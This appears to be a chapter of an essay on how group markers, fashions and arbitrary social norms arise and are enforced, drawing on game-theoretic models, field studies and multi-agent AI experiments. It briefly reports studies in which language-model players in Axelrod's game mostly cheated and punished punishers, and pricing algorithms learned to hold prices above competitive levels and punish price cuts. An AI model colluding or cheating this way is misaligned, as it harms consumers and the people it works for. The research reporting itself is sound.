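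People did mark their ethnicity, and others could read it. Judges correctly identified the ethnicity of strangers photographed in everyday clothes about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. They were right 80 per cent of the time when the people in the photographs had posed as members of their group, often holding a spade or a fishing spear. Stereotypes misled some judges, who insisted that none of the strangers was Mikea because nobody was wearing a loincloth, though the researchers had not seen anyone wear one for at least 20 years.

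Other findings fit the models badly. If markers help people to coordinate, they should be clearest at the weekly market, where the groups meet most. But judges choosing between two groups correctly identified people dressed for market only 59 per cent of the time, not much better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Mikea informants said that Masikoro tried to trick them there, and Mikea people kept their best clothes for market day to pass as Masikoro. McElreath and colleagues had assumed that nobody gains from wearing the wrong marker, but people haggling over a price can. *The Evolution of Covert Signaling* gives a related reason to dress less distinctively. In its model, ambiguous signals can do better than open ones when people must also work with those unlike themselves.

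In another task, judges chose five strangers for a building team that would travel together and earn double pay if it cooperated best. They were as likely to reject members of their own ethnic group as to pick them. Only 4 of 90 judges gave ethnicity as a reason for trusting someone, and 3 of those 4 preferred a person from another group. Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have wanted a mix of skills for an unfamiliar job, so this is weaker evidence about everyday dealings.

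The groups also differ very little in culture. Answers about gender, food taboos and the supernatural varied hardly more between ethnic groups than between villages. Knowledge of farming, foraging and fishing varied more, but it depended more on the surroundings people grew up in than on their ethnicity. McElreath and colleagues predicted that boundaries of dress and custom would coincide, but these groups differ clearly in dress and only slightly in custom.

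Tucker and colleagues suggest that the markers may once have helped people tell friend from foe. The three identities probably took shape in the seventeenth century, when kings demanded tribute and sent raiding parties. But that history can't fully explain why the styles persist in Madagascar, since Efferson and colleagues' players largely stopped favouring their own shape within 80 periods once it was useless. Some of the styles are practical. The flannel cape of Masikoro men keeps cattle guards warm at dusk, and the paste on Vezo women's faces protects them from the sun. Practical use doesn't explain the hairstyles, though, and Tucker and colleagues leave the purpose of the markers open.

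### What the players make for themselves

In McElreath and colleagues' model, as in Young's models, the payoffs for matching customs are fixed. The payoff for wearing a particular scarf changes, because it depends on which custom the scarf has come to stand for through what people have been wearing and doing. As this payoff rises, people pair scarf and custom more consistently, which raises it further. Efferson and colleagues observed the whole cycle in real players, which makes this the best-tested model so far in which meaning and incentive evolve together.

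The meaning of a scarf still falls short of a norm, because nobody in McElreath and colleagues' villages thinks that a neighbour *ought* to wear red or disapproves of one who doesn't. Macanovic and colleagues' model comes closer, since members who don't display the sign lose their group's trust, but it leaves out direct punishment. The modellers also choose the options in advance, either two customs and two scarves or one sign that people display or don't. The players determine only which scarf goes with which custom, or how many people display the sign.

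Real groups can turn a side effect of their work into a new marker. Vezo men's hair often turns yellow from swimming in the sea when they fish, and some now bleach it to strengthen the effect, which has become a style. A group may also need a new marker because outsiders have learned to copy the old one. Macanovic and colleagues suggest that groups might replace their signs repeatedly for this reason, but the players in their model have only one sign available.

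## Why fashions keep changing

A group marker is of little use once outsiders copy it, and people copy marks of high rank because they often gain by passing for someone of higher status. The German sociologist Georg Simmel built a theory of fashion on this in 1904. According to his essay, reprinted as *Fashion* (1957), the elite takes up a new style, other people imitate it to hide the difference in class, and the elite then abandons it for a newer one. Simmel thought that this happens faster as wealth grows, and that classless societies have no fashion.

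### Chasing and escaping

Suppose a town has a high-status and a low-status group, and everyone wears style A or style B. A high-status person gains $h$ from meeting a low-status person who dresses differently, and a low-status person gains $l$ from meeting a high-status person who dresses the same. No one gains from any other meeting. Let $x$ be the share of the high-status group wearing A, and $y$ the share of the low-status group wearing A.

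A high-status person then earns $h(1-y)$ on average in A and $hy$ in B, so the advantage of A is $-h(2y-1)$. For a low-status person, A pays $lx$ and B pays $l(1-x)$, which makes the advantage $l(2x-1)$. If people copy the more successful members of their own group, as in the replicator equation, the shares change at the rates

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -h\,x(1-x)(2y-1), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = l\,y(1-y)(2x-1).$$

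Low-status people move towards A whenever more than half of the high-status group wears it. High-status people move away from A whenever more than half of the low-status group wears it. With $h = l = 1$, and a start at 80 and 50 per cent, the town goes through these stages:

| Time | High-status people in A | Low-status people in A | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% | Low-status people take up A |
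| 3.5 | 50% | 80% | High-status people go on deserting A |
| 7 | 20% | 50% | Low-status people follow them to B |
| 10.5 | 50% | 20% | High-status people go on returning to A |
| 14 | 80% | 50% | The cycle starts again |

The swings never die down or grow. To see why, consider the quantity $Q = [x(1-x)]^{l}\,[y(1-y)]^{h}$. Its logarithm changes at the rate

$$l\,\frac{1-2x}{x(1-x)}\frac{dx}{dt} + h\,\frac{1-2y}{y(1-y)}\frac{dy}{dt} = lh(2x-1)(2y-1) - lh(2x-1)(2y-1) = 0,$$

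so $Q$ keeps its starting value for ever. It is largest when both shares are one half, and it falls in every direction away from that point. If both groups start with some people in each style, the combinations of $x$ and $y$ with the same $Q$ therefore form a closed loop around one half, and the town goes round its loop without end. The one exception is a town that starts with exactly half of each group in A, which stays put. A town where everyone in each group dresses alike also stays put, because nobody has a differently dressed member of their own group to copy.

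The strengths $h$ and $l$ determine how fast the cycle runs and how widely each group swings. A small loop takes about $12.6/\sqrt{hl}$ units of time, so if low-status people care four times as much about matching, fashions change twice as fast. The group that cares more also swings more widely. With $l = 4$ and $h = 1$, the high-status share still moves between 20 and 80 per cent, but the low-status share moves between 4 and 96. Neither group gains from these changes, since over a full cycle each earns, on average, what it would have earned if half of each group had worn A throughout.

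These perfect loops are fragile. If a few people in each group pick a style at random, the swings shrink until both groups are at one half. If everybody reconsiders at the same moment once a season, the swings widen. Other models have sturdier cycles. Corneo and Jeanne (1994), in *A Theory of Fashion Based on Segmented Communication*, describe a 1992 model by the economist Kiminori Matsuyama in which conformists chase nonconformists and the population can settle into a *limit cycle*, a loop it returns to after a disturbance. *Hipsters and the Cool* (2019) has only one class of players, who want both to fit in with their own group and to be distinctive. They settle down if they meet at random, but typically never do if they interact only with their neighbours in a realistic social network.

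### Cycles that everyone foresees

The people in the town only copy, but fashions can also cycle when people are not short-sighted, as the economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler showed in 1990. Corneo and Jeanne summarise Karni and Schmeidler's model as a game of complete information, in which every player knows the whole structure of the game, including what everyone else wants. The players belong to different social classes and to overlapping generations, so new people keep entering while earlier ones are still playing. The game has more than one equilibrium, and in some of them demand for a good rises and falls in a cycle.

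Players in such an equilibrium know that the style they are choosing will go out of fashion, but choosing it is still their best option. Fashions change in this model even though nobody's tastes do. High-status people always want to be among other high-status people and apart from the rest, but the clothes that achieve this keep changing. The model takes the styles as given, so demand can only move among options that existed from the start.

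### A designer who profits from change

Pesendorfer (1995), in *Design Innovation and Fashion Cycles*, added a single designer with a reason to create new styles. Consumers are of a high or a low type, which others cannot see. All of them prefer to spend time with high types, and high types value this more than low types do. People who wear the current design meet each other at random, and so do people who don't wear it. The designer can create a new design at a fixed cost and then produce copies at no further cost.

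Suppose there are 100 high types and 200 low types. Meeting a high type is worth 12 to a high type and 6 to a low type, and meeting a low type is worth nothing. Before anyone pays for a design, the values are:

| Who wears the design | Worth to each high type | Worth to each low type |
|---|---|---|
| High types only | 12 | 0 |
| Everyone, or nobody | 4 | 2 |

The designer starts with a price of 11. High types buy, because without the design they would be left among the low types, while low types find 11 too much for a benefit of 6. This brings in 1,100. Once the high types have bought, the designer can earn up to 400 more by cutting the price to 2, at which low types buy too. But now everyone wears the design, so it no longer tells anyone anything, and the high types are ready to pay for a new one. As long as a new design costs less to create than it will earn, the designer brings one out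 and the cycle repeats. (This sketch leaves out buyers who wait for the price to fall.)

The example also shows why Pesendorfer concluded that banning fashion could make all consumers better off. While the price is 11, high types end up with 1 and low types with 0, compared with 4 and 2 without fashion. But no high type wants to be the only one to stop buying, so they face the same kind of social dilemma as the promotion rivals who both buy expensive clothes. Competition among designers doesn't necessarily help, because Pesendorfer found that several competing designers may change fashions less often than a monopolist and charge more.

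In *Fashion Cycles in Economics* (2004), Coelho, Klein and McClure considered Pesendorfer's model close to worthless. They point out that a guest who finds others at a party in the same outfit is usually dismayed, whereas Pesendorfer's high types pay more for a design when more high types wear it. Designers also don't keep a monopoly for long. In the eighteenth century, a wooden doll dressed in the season's Paris style was sent each year to cities as far away as St Petersburg and Boston, where dressmakers copied it. Coelho and colleagues attribute the high price of fashionable clothes mainly to materials, workmanship and the maker's reputation. They also object that Pesendorfer assumes a key part of his result, namely that the designer's advertising gets consumers to agree on the newest design and that they can no longer agree on an old one, which makes old designs worthless.

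Pesendorfer's *Response to "Fashion Cycles in Economics"* (2004) restates the mechanism more simply. A fashion good works as a signal, for example of wealth, while its price is high enough to keep low types out. Producers later cut the price to sell to them, the signal loses its value, and there is room for a new fashion. The point about identical outfits doesn't undermine this mechanism, since two people can share a recognisable look without wearing the same dress. The point about copying is a more serious problem. If cheap copies reach everyone within a season, price can't separate the types, and something else has to delay the imitators.

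### Places that only locals know

Corneo and Jeanne suggest that information can keep fashions changing. In their example, tourists want to sit in cafés full of locals, and locals want to avoid tourists. When too many tourists have found a café, some locals move to a lesser-known one. The news spreads first among other locals, and for a time the new café has the better atmosphere. Then tourists hear of it, and the locals who mind most look for another.

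The formal version has an old café that everybody knows and a new one that costs more to visit. People learn of the new one by talking to someone who already knows about it. Corneo and Jeanne prove that some people go to the new café if and only if a larger share of locals than of tourists knows about it. If locals talk mostly to locals, this gap can widen at first, so the café grows more popular. Eventually everyone has heard of it, the gap closes and the café empties. If locals and tourists talked to each other as readily as among themselves, any initial gap would only shrink.

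The café can be fashionable whether or not it is expensive. More generally, *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* (2026) argues that a high cost is neither necessary nor sufficient to make something a status symbol. A community can come to treat an arbitrary item as a mark of status because its members observe and imitate each other, and an expensive item can lose its meaning as the culture drifts.

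### Cycles in the record

There is good evidence that styles come and go in waves. Nautilus reports a study by Zajdela, Abrams and colleagues, who turned about 37,000 designs from 1869 onwards into numerical data. Styles peaked roughly every two decades, and hemlines showed one of the clearest cycles. The researchers explain this with a model in which people want to conform but also to differ from the recent past. The model works without two classes, so the twenty-year wave doesn't show whether Simmel was right about the elite.

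*Fashion and art cycles are driven by counter-dominance signals of elite competition* (2019) tracks the popularity of musical styles and the instruments used in them. Unpopular styles tended to share instruments with popular ones, which fits Simmel's account of imitation. But new styles tended to use instruments in a way opposed to the dominant styles. This suggests that change often begins with outsiders rejecting the dominant style, whereas in Simmel's account it begins with the elite abandoning its own.

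Office dress looks more like this than like Simmel's account. Miners and factory workers wore jeans long before the well-off did. In Silicon Valley, according to Ford in *When Do Unspoken Social Rules Become Fashion Laws?*, casual clothes became a dress code of their own, and one investor advised never backing a technology executive who wears a suit. The rule has reversed, but people are still penalized for breaking it.

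### Outlawing imitation

Governments also tried to restrain imitators with *sumptuary laws*, which restricted spending on clothes, food and other luxuries, often by rank. An English act of 1337 limited fur to earls, barons, knights, senior clergy and people who spent at least £100 a year. Another, in 1363, set out what each class could wear. Wages had risen after the Black Death, and more people could afford to dress like the elite.

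Pesendorfer argued that such laws could be efficient because they sort people without wasting resources on new designs. In the example with 300 consumers, a law that reserved one design for high types would give each of them 12 and the low types nothing, for a total of 1,200, compared with 800 without any fashion. The law is efficient in the economist's sense, but all the gain goes to the high types, and each low type loses 2. Coelho and colleagues add that the laws restricted materials such as silk and gold thread, and that the designs themselves were unimportant.

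The two-group model shows how strict a law would have to be. Suppose that low-status people who wear A face an expected penalty of $F$, so that the advantage of A for them falls to $l(2x-1) - F$. If $F$ is at least as large as $l$, wearing A never pays for them. They give it up, the high-status group adopts it, and the cycle ends. If $F$ is smaller than $l$, the cycle continues, with averages over a full cycle of

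$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{F}{2l}, \qquad \bar{y} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

In this model a weak law does not reduce imitation. A penalty half as large as $l$ leaves the average share of low-status people in A at 50 per cent and raises the high-status share to 75 per cent. This is because the high-status group abandons A only when more than half of the low-status group wears it, and the penalty does not change that threshold. High-status people therefore stay in A for longer, which makes it attractive enough for low-status people to risk a fine.

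Historians generally report that compliance with laws on luxury was poor. Governments enacted similar laws again and again, and records of prosecutions in England are scarce. The repetition alone doesn't prove poor compliance, since legislators also had to keep up with new garments. But Venice set up a board of three officials for its luxury laws in 1514, later added two supervisors, and then gave the board power to make laws itself, which suggests that the first arrangement was not enough. In the sixteenth century the French essayist Montaigne complained that reserving velvet and gold braid for princes only made everyone else want them more.

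People also got round the laws by inventing garments that the laws did not cover. In a story from the late fourteenth century, the Florentine writer Franco Sacchetti describes an official who stops a woman for wearing too many buttons. She answers that they are studs, since they have no shanks and her dress has no buttonholes. The story is comic fiction, but it shows how a ban could lead to a new kind of garment.

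### Endless change under a fixed rule

In the two-group model, the fashionable style keeps changing forever under a fixed payoff rule. High-status people always gain $h$ by dressing differently from the low-status group, and low-status people always gain $l$ by matching the high-status group. The incentive to wear style A changes only because the other group changes its clothes, so the model fails the test that payoffs must change because the norm's content changes. People in the model can also choose only between styles A and B, and Karni and Schmeidler's players likewise choose from a fixed set.

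In Pesendorfer's model, new content appears because people's behaviour has made the old content useless. This brings it closer than the other models to the longer loop between norms, payoffs and behaviour. But a new design is only a new label. Nobody cares how it looks, its wearers have no part in creating it, and the rule that people meet others wearing the same design never changes.

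## How arbitrary rules are enforced

Sumptuary laws depended on officials, who seem to have brought few cases. Neighbours and colleagues enforce most dress rules, and many rules that look pointless from outside, often with no more than a remark. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) cites ethnographers who studied the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four hours or more a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a fire and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used 9, and they shot most of their game with shotguns. One man makes much longer arrows with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

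A man who breaks his group's rule about feathers does the other men no material harm. Theorists can explain quite well how the group gets him to obey, but they have had more trouble explaining why the rule is about feathers.

### Punishment can hold almost any rule in place

In 1992 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who later helped to build the model of the two villages and their scarves, showed that punishment can sustain almost any behaviour, whatever else the behaviour does to the group. Suppose that keeping a rule costs a person $c$ and produces a benefit $b$, which all $n$ members of the group share equally. Someone who breaks the rule saves $c$, loses $b/n$, and suffers a penalty $p$ from each of the others. Breaking the rule stops paying when

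$$c - \frac{b}{n} < (n-1)\,p.$$

As with the spread of a convention, the benefit to everyone else makes no difference, and the rule-breaker's own share is tiny in a large group.

In a hypothetical office of twelve people, everyone wears a suit. Wearing a suit reduces a person's comfort by 5 units, and a rule-breaker loses 1 unit for each colleague who disapproves. Each suit also makes the firm run the air conditioning harder, which costs 12 units that the staff share equally through smaller bonuses. Each person would be 17 units better off if all twelve wore jeans. But nobody switches, because a person who switches alone gains 5 units of comfort and 1 unit of bonus and loses 11 to disapproval. Disapproval from seven of the eleven colleagues would be enough to deter the switch.

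Getting a better rule adopted is harder still. *Normative Conflict and Normative Change* (Noblit and Hadfield, 2023) considers a reformer who both follows a new rule and punishes people who keep to the old one. If each act of punishment lowers the punisher's payoff by $k$, the reformer's private gain has to exceed $(n-1)(p+k)$. With $k$ at half a unit, the office reformer would have to gain more than 16.5 units but gains only 6. The result is much the same if people punish by refusing to help offenders. Noblit and Hadfield cite an earlier model of that kind, in which an alternative rule could not spread even though everyone in the group would have preferred it.

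Noblit and Hadfield then look for a way to change the rule by letting people give in to a reformer. Suppose one colleague starts wearing jeans and punishing those who wear suits, and another considers following. The follower gains 6 units and ends the conflict with the reformer, but loses 15 units by starting a conflict with the ten who still wear suits. Following is therefore worthwhile only if conflict with the reformer would reduce the follower's payoff by more than 9 units, six times as much as conflict with an ordinary colleague. Noblit and Hadfield find that such changes benefit the group, but they call their assumptions highly restrictive. The reformer's power has to come from the new behaviour itself, not from allies. The Chinese families who pledged not to bind their daughters' feet did have allies, so none of them had to face the whole village alone.

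People do punish in support of harmful rules. In an experiment published in 2017, the economist Klaus Abbink and his colleagues let people pay into a common fund, where each contribution lost money for both the contributor and the group. Groups whose members could punish each other contributed more, and so earned less, than groups without punishment. In a second experiment, most participants judged it inappropriate to contribute nothing, although doing so was best for everyone. The participants presumably brought this rule with them from ordinary life, where contributing usually helps. So the experiment shows that people enforce a familiar rule where it does damage, but not that they would enforce just any rule.

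### What gives people a reason to punish

Boyd and Richerson's condition assumes that people will punish. But punishing has a downside for the punisher, even if it is only an awkward moment, and people who never punish benefit from it just as much. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe how punishment can spread at first if punishers gain more from it than they lose, but only to a modest share of the group. Beyond that point, people who obey the rule and leave the punishing to others do better.

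The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a remedy in 1986. His simulated players differed in boldness, or how readily they cheated, and in vengefulness, or how readily they punished cheating they saw. More successful players left more successors. After 100 generations, a norm against cheating was only partly established. Axelrod then added a *metanorm*, a rule that people should punish breaches of other rules. Players might now punish anyone who saw cheating and let it pass. Boldness fell, vengefulness rose, and the norm held.

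A metanorm seems to need another rule behind it, against people who fail to punish the lenient, and so on without end. Axelrod's model avoids this regress by assuming that the same vengefulness drives both kinds of punishment, so anyone who punishes cheats is equally ready to punish those who let cheats off. That is plausible for some people, but a different model might separate the two. The result is also less solid than its fame suggests. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt the model in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* and found that they could get the opposite results by running it for longer or slightly changing some of its parameters.

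A metanorm can also protect any norm, including a harmful one. *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues, who had language models play a version of Axelrod's game. When the prompts told the players to be very bold and vengeful, in two of the ten runs nearly all of them cheated, and players who punished cheating were themselves punished. Horiguchi and colleagues think the other players saw punishing cheaters as a disruption of order.

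Groups can also decide by vote whether to have sanctions, but in all these models each person chooses separately whether to punish.

### What silly rules reveal

Whether people can safely rely on a rule thus depends on how many others will punish those who break it, which members of a group can't see directly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that pointless rules help them find out. They call a rule *important* if following it directly gives someone else a material benefit, as with a speed limit, and *silly* if it doesn't, as with a dress code that requires people to cover their heads in public. Silly rules, they add, can still matter a great deal to the people who follow them. Dress rules aren't always silly in this sense. In the two villages, wearing the wrong scarf led to mismatched deals that left both partners worse off.

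In the model, everyone in a group knows the rules but not the share of members who punish. Members meet in pairs, one as the potential victim and the other as a bystander, and a rule drawn at random governs each meeting. An outsider breaks the rule unless the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys it and loses 1 when the outsider breaks it. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses. In every meeting, punishers give up a small part of their payoff to signal that they will punish. Members learn from these signals, and at any time they can leave for good with a payoff of zero. Staying is worthwhile only if more than half of the members are punishers, and the required share is slightly higher when signalling reduces payoffs.

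Silly rules here add meetings without replacing important rules. If a share $d$ of the rules is silly, a member goes through $1/(1-d)$ meetings on average for each one that involves an important rule. When $d$ is 0.9, that is ten meetings, nine of which put nothing at risk.

Suppose that signalling is free. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that as $d$ approaches 1, a member does as well as someone who knew the share of punishers from the start. Their proof has the member stay for $1/\sqrt{1-d}$ meetings and then decide whether to leave. The number of those meetings that involve an important rule is, on average,

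$$(1-d)\times\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-d}} = \sqrt{1-d}.$$

When $d$ is 0.99, the member watches 10 meetings, of which 0.1 matter on average. When $d$ is 0.9999, the member watches 100, of which 0.01 matter on average. As $d$ approaches 1, the evidence grows without limit and the risk of gathering it falls to zero.

Signalling usually does cost something, so they simulated groups of 100 members, with 1,000 groups for each setting. They compared three situations:

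| Situation | Members who punish | Members' initial estimate | Groups with many silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled group | 60% | 60%, held firmly | Shrink and collapse when signalling is expensive |
| False alarm | 60% | 60%, held loosely | Survive more often than groups with few silly rules |
| Real loss of punishers | 40% | 60%, held loosely | Collapse sooner than groups with few silly rules |

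In the settled group, members were as confident as if they had already met 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers, so they had little left to learn and silly rules only lowered their payoffs. When each signal lowered a member's payoff by 0.02, groups with the most silly rules collapsed quickly, while groups with the fewest kept their size. With 60 per cent punishers, a member gains 0.2 on average as the victim under an important rule and is the victim half the time, which makes 0.1 per important meeting. At a density of 0.9, a punisher loses 0.2 on ten signals for each important meeting. Punishers therefore do better by leaving, and once enough of them have left, the others have no reason to stay.

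To model the false alarm, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the punishers in place and weakened everyone's confidence, as a rumour might. Members still estimated the share of punishers at 60 per cent, but that estimate now rested on the equivalent of two meetings instead of fifty. One encounter with a non-punisher then cuts the estimate to 40 per cent, whereas a member of the settled group would need to meet eleven in a row before it fell below half. Members of a group with few silly rules have to risk real losses to learn that the alarm was false, and many leave first. When signalling was only a small burden and the density of silly rules was 0.9, about 75 per cent of groups still existed after 250 time steps, each long enough for one important meeting on average. These groups did best, but they still lost about half their members, leaving about 50. Groups with fewer silly rules that survived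 had lost most of their members before they stabilised.

When the share of punishers did fall to 40 per cent, most groups with many silly rules collapsed within a few time steps, while the others lasted longer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count the faster collapse as an advantage, because members were by then worse off staying than leaving. In *Pervasive Spurious Normativity*, Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar result for outsiders deciding whether to join, who get a higher payoff from a community with many silly rules.

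The model depends on the assumption that the same people punish breaches of both silly and important rules. If a colleague who remarks on your jeans would ignore the theft of your laptop, then you learn nothing about how theft is punished by watching the dress code being enforced, or you are misled. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build in this link by having each member punish either every offence or none. The model explains why silly rules might be useful, but not how a group acquires them. Members cannot propose or drop rules, and any silly rule would work as well as any other.

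### Two forbidden berries

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020 preprint; journal version 2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether silly rules would help players who had to learn how to punish. Their players were neural networks trained by *reinforcement learning*, which makes actions that lead to reward more frequent. Each game put 8 players from a population of 12 on a grid with 24 colours of berry. A berry was worth 4 points, but one colour was poisonous. A player who ate it felt no effect for 100 steps, after which every berry was worth only 1 point to that player. By then the player had eaten many other berries, which made the cause very hard to find.

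Players could also fire a beam at each other. Firing it successfully cost the user 20 points and the target 35. There were three versions of the game:

- With no rules, that was all.
- With one taboo, a player who ate the poisonous berry changed colour in the eyes of the others, though not in their own. Anyone who hit a marked player received 35 points, a net gain of 15, and the mark disappeared.
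- With two taboos, the same happened to players who ate a second, harmless berry.

Without rules, the players never learned to avoid the poison. With rules, they first stopped firing at unmarked players, then became good at hitting marked ones, and only then began to avoid the forbidden berries. They had no reason to comply until others could punish reliably. The second taboo at first led to more forbidden eating and more punishment. Later, players with two taboos spent longer free of poison than players with one, and ate fewer forbidden berries in total even though there were twice as many to avoid.

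Players with two taboos outscored those with one only in the middle of training. Punishing a marked player lowers the group's total by 20 points, and hitting an unmarked one lowers it by 55, so the punishment that keeps players healthy can lower the total by more than good health raises it. The second taboo did have a lasting benefit for accuracy, since some populations with one taboo went back to firing at unmarked players and those with two did not. The extra taboo seems to have given players more practice at recognizing and hitting marked players, and the skill carried over to enforcing the rule that mattered. Its advantage tended to be larger when there were more kinds of berry or when the poison took longer to act, though the pattern was uneven.

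Real food rules can work like the poison taboo. Köster and colleagues mention Latin American groups who add ash to the pot when they cook maize. Most cannot explain the practice except as tradition, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, a fatal disease.

The experiment doesn't solve the problem that Henrich and Boyd raised, because players who punished correctly gained a net 15 points, which the experimenters provided. The players also couldn't make or change the rules, because the program decided which berries left a mark. Köster and colleagues acknowledge as a clear limitation that they did not show norms emerging. They compare their set-up to medieval Iceland, where an official called the lawspeaker declared the rules and private people enforced them.

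### Learning a rule by watching who gets punished

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2023) removes the lawspeaker. Players can again hit each other with a beam, but no program tells them who deserves it. Whenever one player has another within range, firing counts as disapproval and not firing counts as approval. All players receive a record of every such choice, along with what the player who made it could see at the time. Vinitsky and colleagues compare the record to gossip, or to a database of every time one driver honked at another.

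Each player uses this record to train a *classifier*, a part of its network that predicts whether the group would approve or disapprove of what another player is doing. Each player also has a built-in motive to punish what the group disapproves of. Together, these make chance patterns of disapproval reinforce themselves. Suppose a new office has no dress code, but people occasionally criticize each other's clothes, and by chance six of the first ten criticisms are about jeans. A newcomer who wants to share the group's disapproval will criticize jeans too, making it seven out of eleven. The next newcomer then has slightly stronger evidence of a rule against jeans, even though nobody chose one.

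In two games where players were tempted to leave the work to others, groups of these agents developed norms that reduced this free-riding and led them to cooperate in the same way. Each player's reward rose on average. The norms were not always the best available, since other ways of cooperating might have brought higher rewards. Vinitsky and colleagues see this as a strength of the model, because real norms are not always the best available either.

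Of the models so far, this one comes closest to the longer loop between norms, payoffs and behaviour. What players punish determines which actions pay, the payoffs change what players do, and the record of what they punish shapes what they punish next. Two things remain fixed. The designers built in the players' wish to side with the group, which plays the role that metanorms played in Axelrod's model. The range of possible rules is also limited, because players change colour according to what they have done recently, and a classifier can only label conduct as wrong if the colours reveal it.

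### Why almost anything can become a norm

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, offer a general explanation for why norms have such varied content. They suppose that a person decides what to do much as a large language model continues a text, by predicting what someone like them would do in a situation like this one. People therefore repeat what they have seen done, and a convention is a pattern that people repeat because of the weight of precedent. Approval and disapproval are behaviour too, so people also repeat what they have seen others frown upon. A norm exists when a pattern of disapproval has itself become a convention among strangers. (Family and friends can set their own customs, a contrast the group drew in an earlier statement of the theory, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative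 artificial intelligence* (2024).)

This process works the same way whether or not the rule does any good. A frown at bright feathers sets a precedent just as a frown at theft does. Leibo and colleagues allow that some norms, such as those that cooperation depends on, are probably not arbitrary, but they say the way norms arise and persist does little to limit what they require.

The evidence on real customs fits this, with qualifications. *In Search of Machine Normativity* cites a study of the distance that people in 42 countries prefer to keep from strangers. People in warmer climates stand closer together, but Hungarians differ markedly from their neighbours in Ukraine and Slovakia. Harvest shares in more than 300 Indian villages resemble the Illinois farm leases. They are nearly uniform within a village but differ even between villages with similar soil and rainfall. Circumstances seem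 to limit which rules are possible, and precedent seems to determine which of those rules people follow.

On this theory, disapproval works mainly by informing people. If you complain to a friend that the prime minister's conduct was inappropriate, the prime minister suffers no penalty, but your friend's idea of how prime ministers should behave changes. In Boyd and Richerson's formula, the remark has no effect because it changes nobody's payoff. Leibo and colleagues go further and argue that theorists can do without payoffs altogether. They say their theory needs one mechanism, while the usual approach needs both a drive to maximise and a list of what each person values.

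Counting this as a single mechanism is doubtful, because the mechanism is a network that has already absorbed a huge record of a society with norms. Much of what a modeller would otherwise write down as payoffs is therefore in the training data. Leibo and colleagues concede that they have less to say about how culture first began. They also conjecture that populations tend to keep their norms and that newcomers adopt them. Most rival theories predict the same, so confirming these conjectures would do little to distinguish between the theories.

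The theory's account of how norms change is more distinctive. *Explicit* norms are those that people can state, such as a clause in a staff handbook, and a group can change them through its procedure for changing rules. *Implicit* norms are those that people follow without being able to state them, such as how close to stand in conversation or, perhaps, what counts as too casual for a client meeting. Leibo and colleagues hold that argument has little effect on implicit norms and that only repetition changes them. One person wearing jeans to a client meeting would change little, because this adds a single weak precedent against thousands of earlier ones set by people in suits.

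If precedent can sustain almost any norm, experiments should leave open which norms emerge. *In Search of Machine Normativity* argues that research on norms among AI systems tends to fix the range of possible norms in advance. Some researchers design the mechanism by which norms spread, some build human-style reasoning about norms into their agents, and some test only for abilities that humans have. In many experiments with groups of language models, researchers also decide what is at stake by telling the models the payoffs and often instructing them to score as highly as possible. The payoffs then largely determine the outcome. Experiments on people have the same fault. Centola and colleagues, for example, paid participants 10 cents each time they matched on a name. But much is known about what people care about outside the laboratory, and very little about what language models would treat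 as important if nobody told them.

The essay proposes three tests for whether a group has a norm. The members' behaviour has to become more alike. This similarity has to depend, now or in the group's past, on members being able to reward or punish each other. And the group has to be able to settle on a different behaviour when researchers run it again under similar conditions. The berry game fails the third test because the same berries leave a mark in every run. Pricing algorithms in a study by Calvano and colleagues pass it. They learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts with temporary price wars, and they arrived at different prices across 1,000 runs with identical settings.

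The essay also discusses an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which twelve copies of a language model decide how much to give one another. Each player writes its own strategy, which can be anything it can express in a sentence of plain English. After each game, the higher-scoring half survive, and new players read the survivors' advice before writing their own strategies. Over ten generations, giving increased among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined among copies of GPT-4o, both since superseded. The players could invent any rule they liked, but the experimenters had already decided that scores would determine which rules survived.

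## Payoffs that shift with the players' behaviour

In most of the models so far, the payoff table is fixed, and players' incentives change only because other people change what they do. In *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016) let the payoffs themselves change. They returned to the original *tragedy of the commons*, in which each herder gains by grazing more animals on the village pasture, but the herders together ruin the grass. Game theorists had usually analysed it as if the grass never changed. In the 2016 model, grazing changes the state of the grass, which in turn changes the payoff from grazing. Modellers call games of this kind *feedback-evolving games*.

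### A pasture that changes the game

Let $n$ be the state of the grass, from 0 (bare) to 1 (lush). Each extreme has its own payoff table, $A_0$ for bare grass and $A_1$ for lush, and in between the payoffs are a weighted average of the two:

$$A(n) = (1-n)A_0 + nA_1.$$

Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2025), in *Coevolutionary dynamics of feedback-evolving games in structured populations*, use payoffs that make this easy to follow. The numbers go to the herder who chooses the row:

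| | Lush, other grazes lightly | Lush, other grazes heavily | Bare, other grazes lightly | Bare, other grazes heavily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Light grazing** | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| **Heavy grazing** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Heavy grazing pays more on lush grass and light grazing pays more on bare grass, whatever the other herder does. (It is odd that two light grazers earn more on bare ground than on lush, but only the difference between the rows affects which habit spreads.) If a share $x$ of the herders graze lightly, the average advantage of light grazing works out at $(1-2n)(1+x)$. The herders and the grass then change together:

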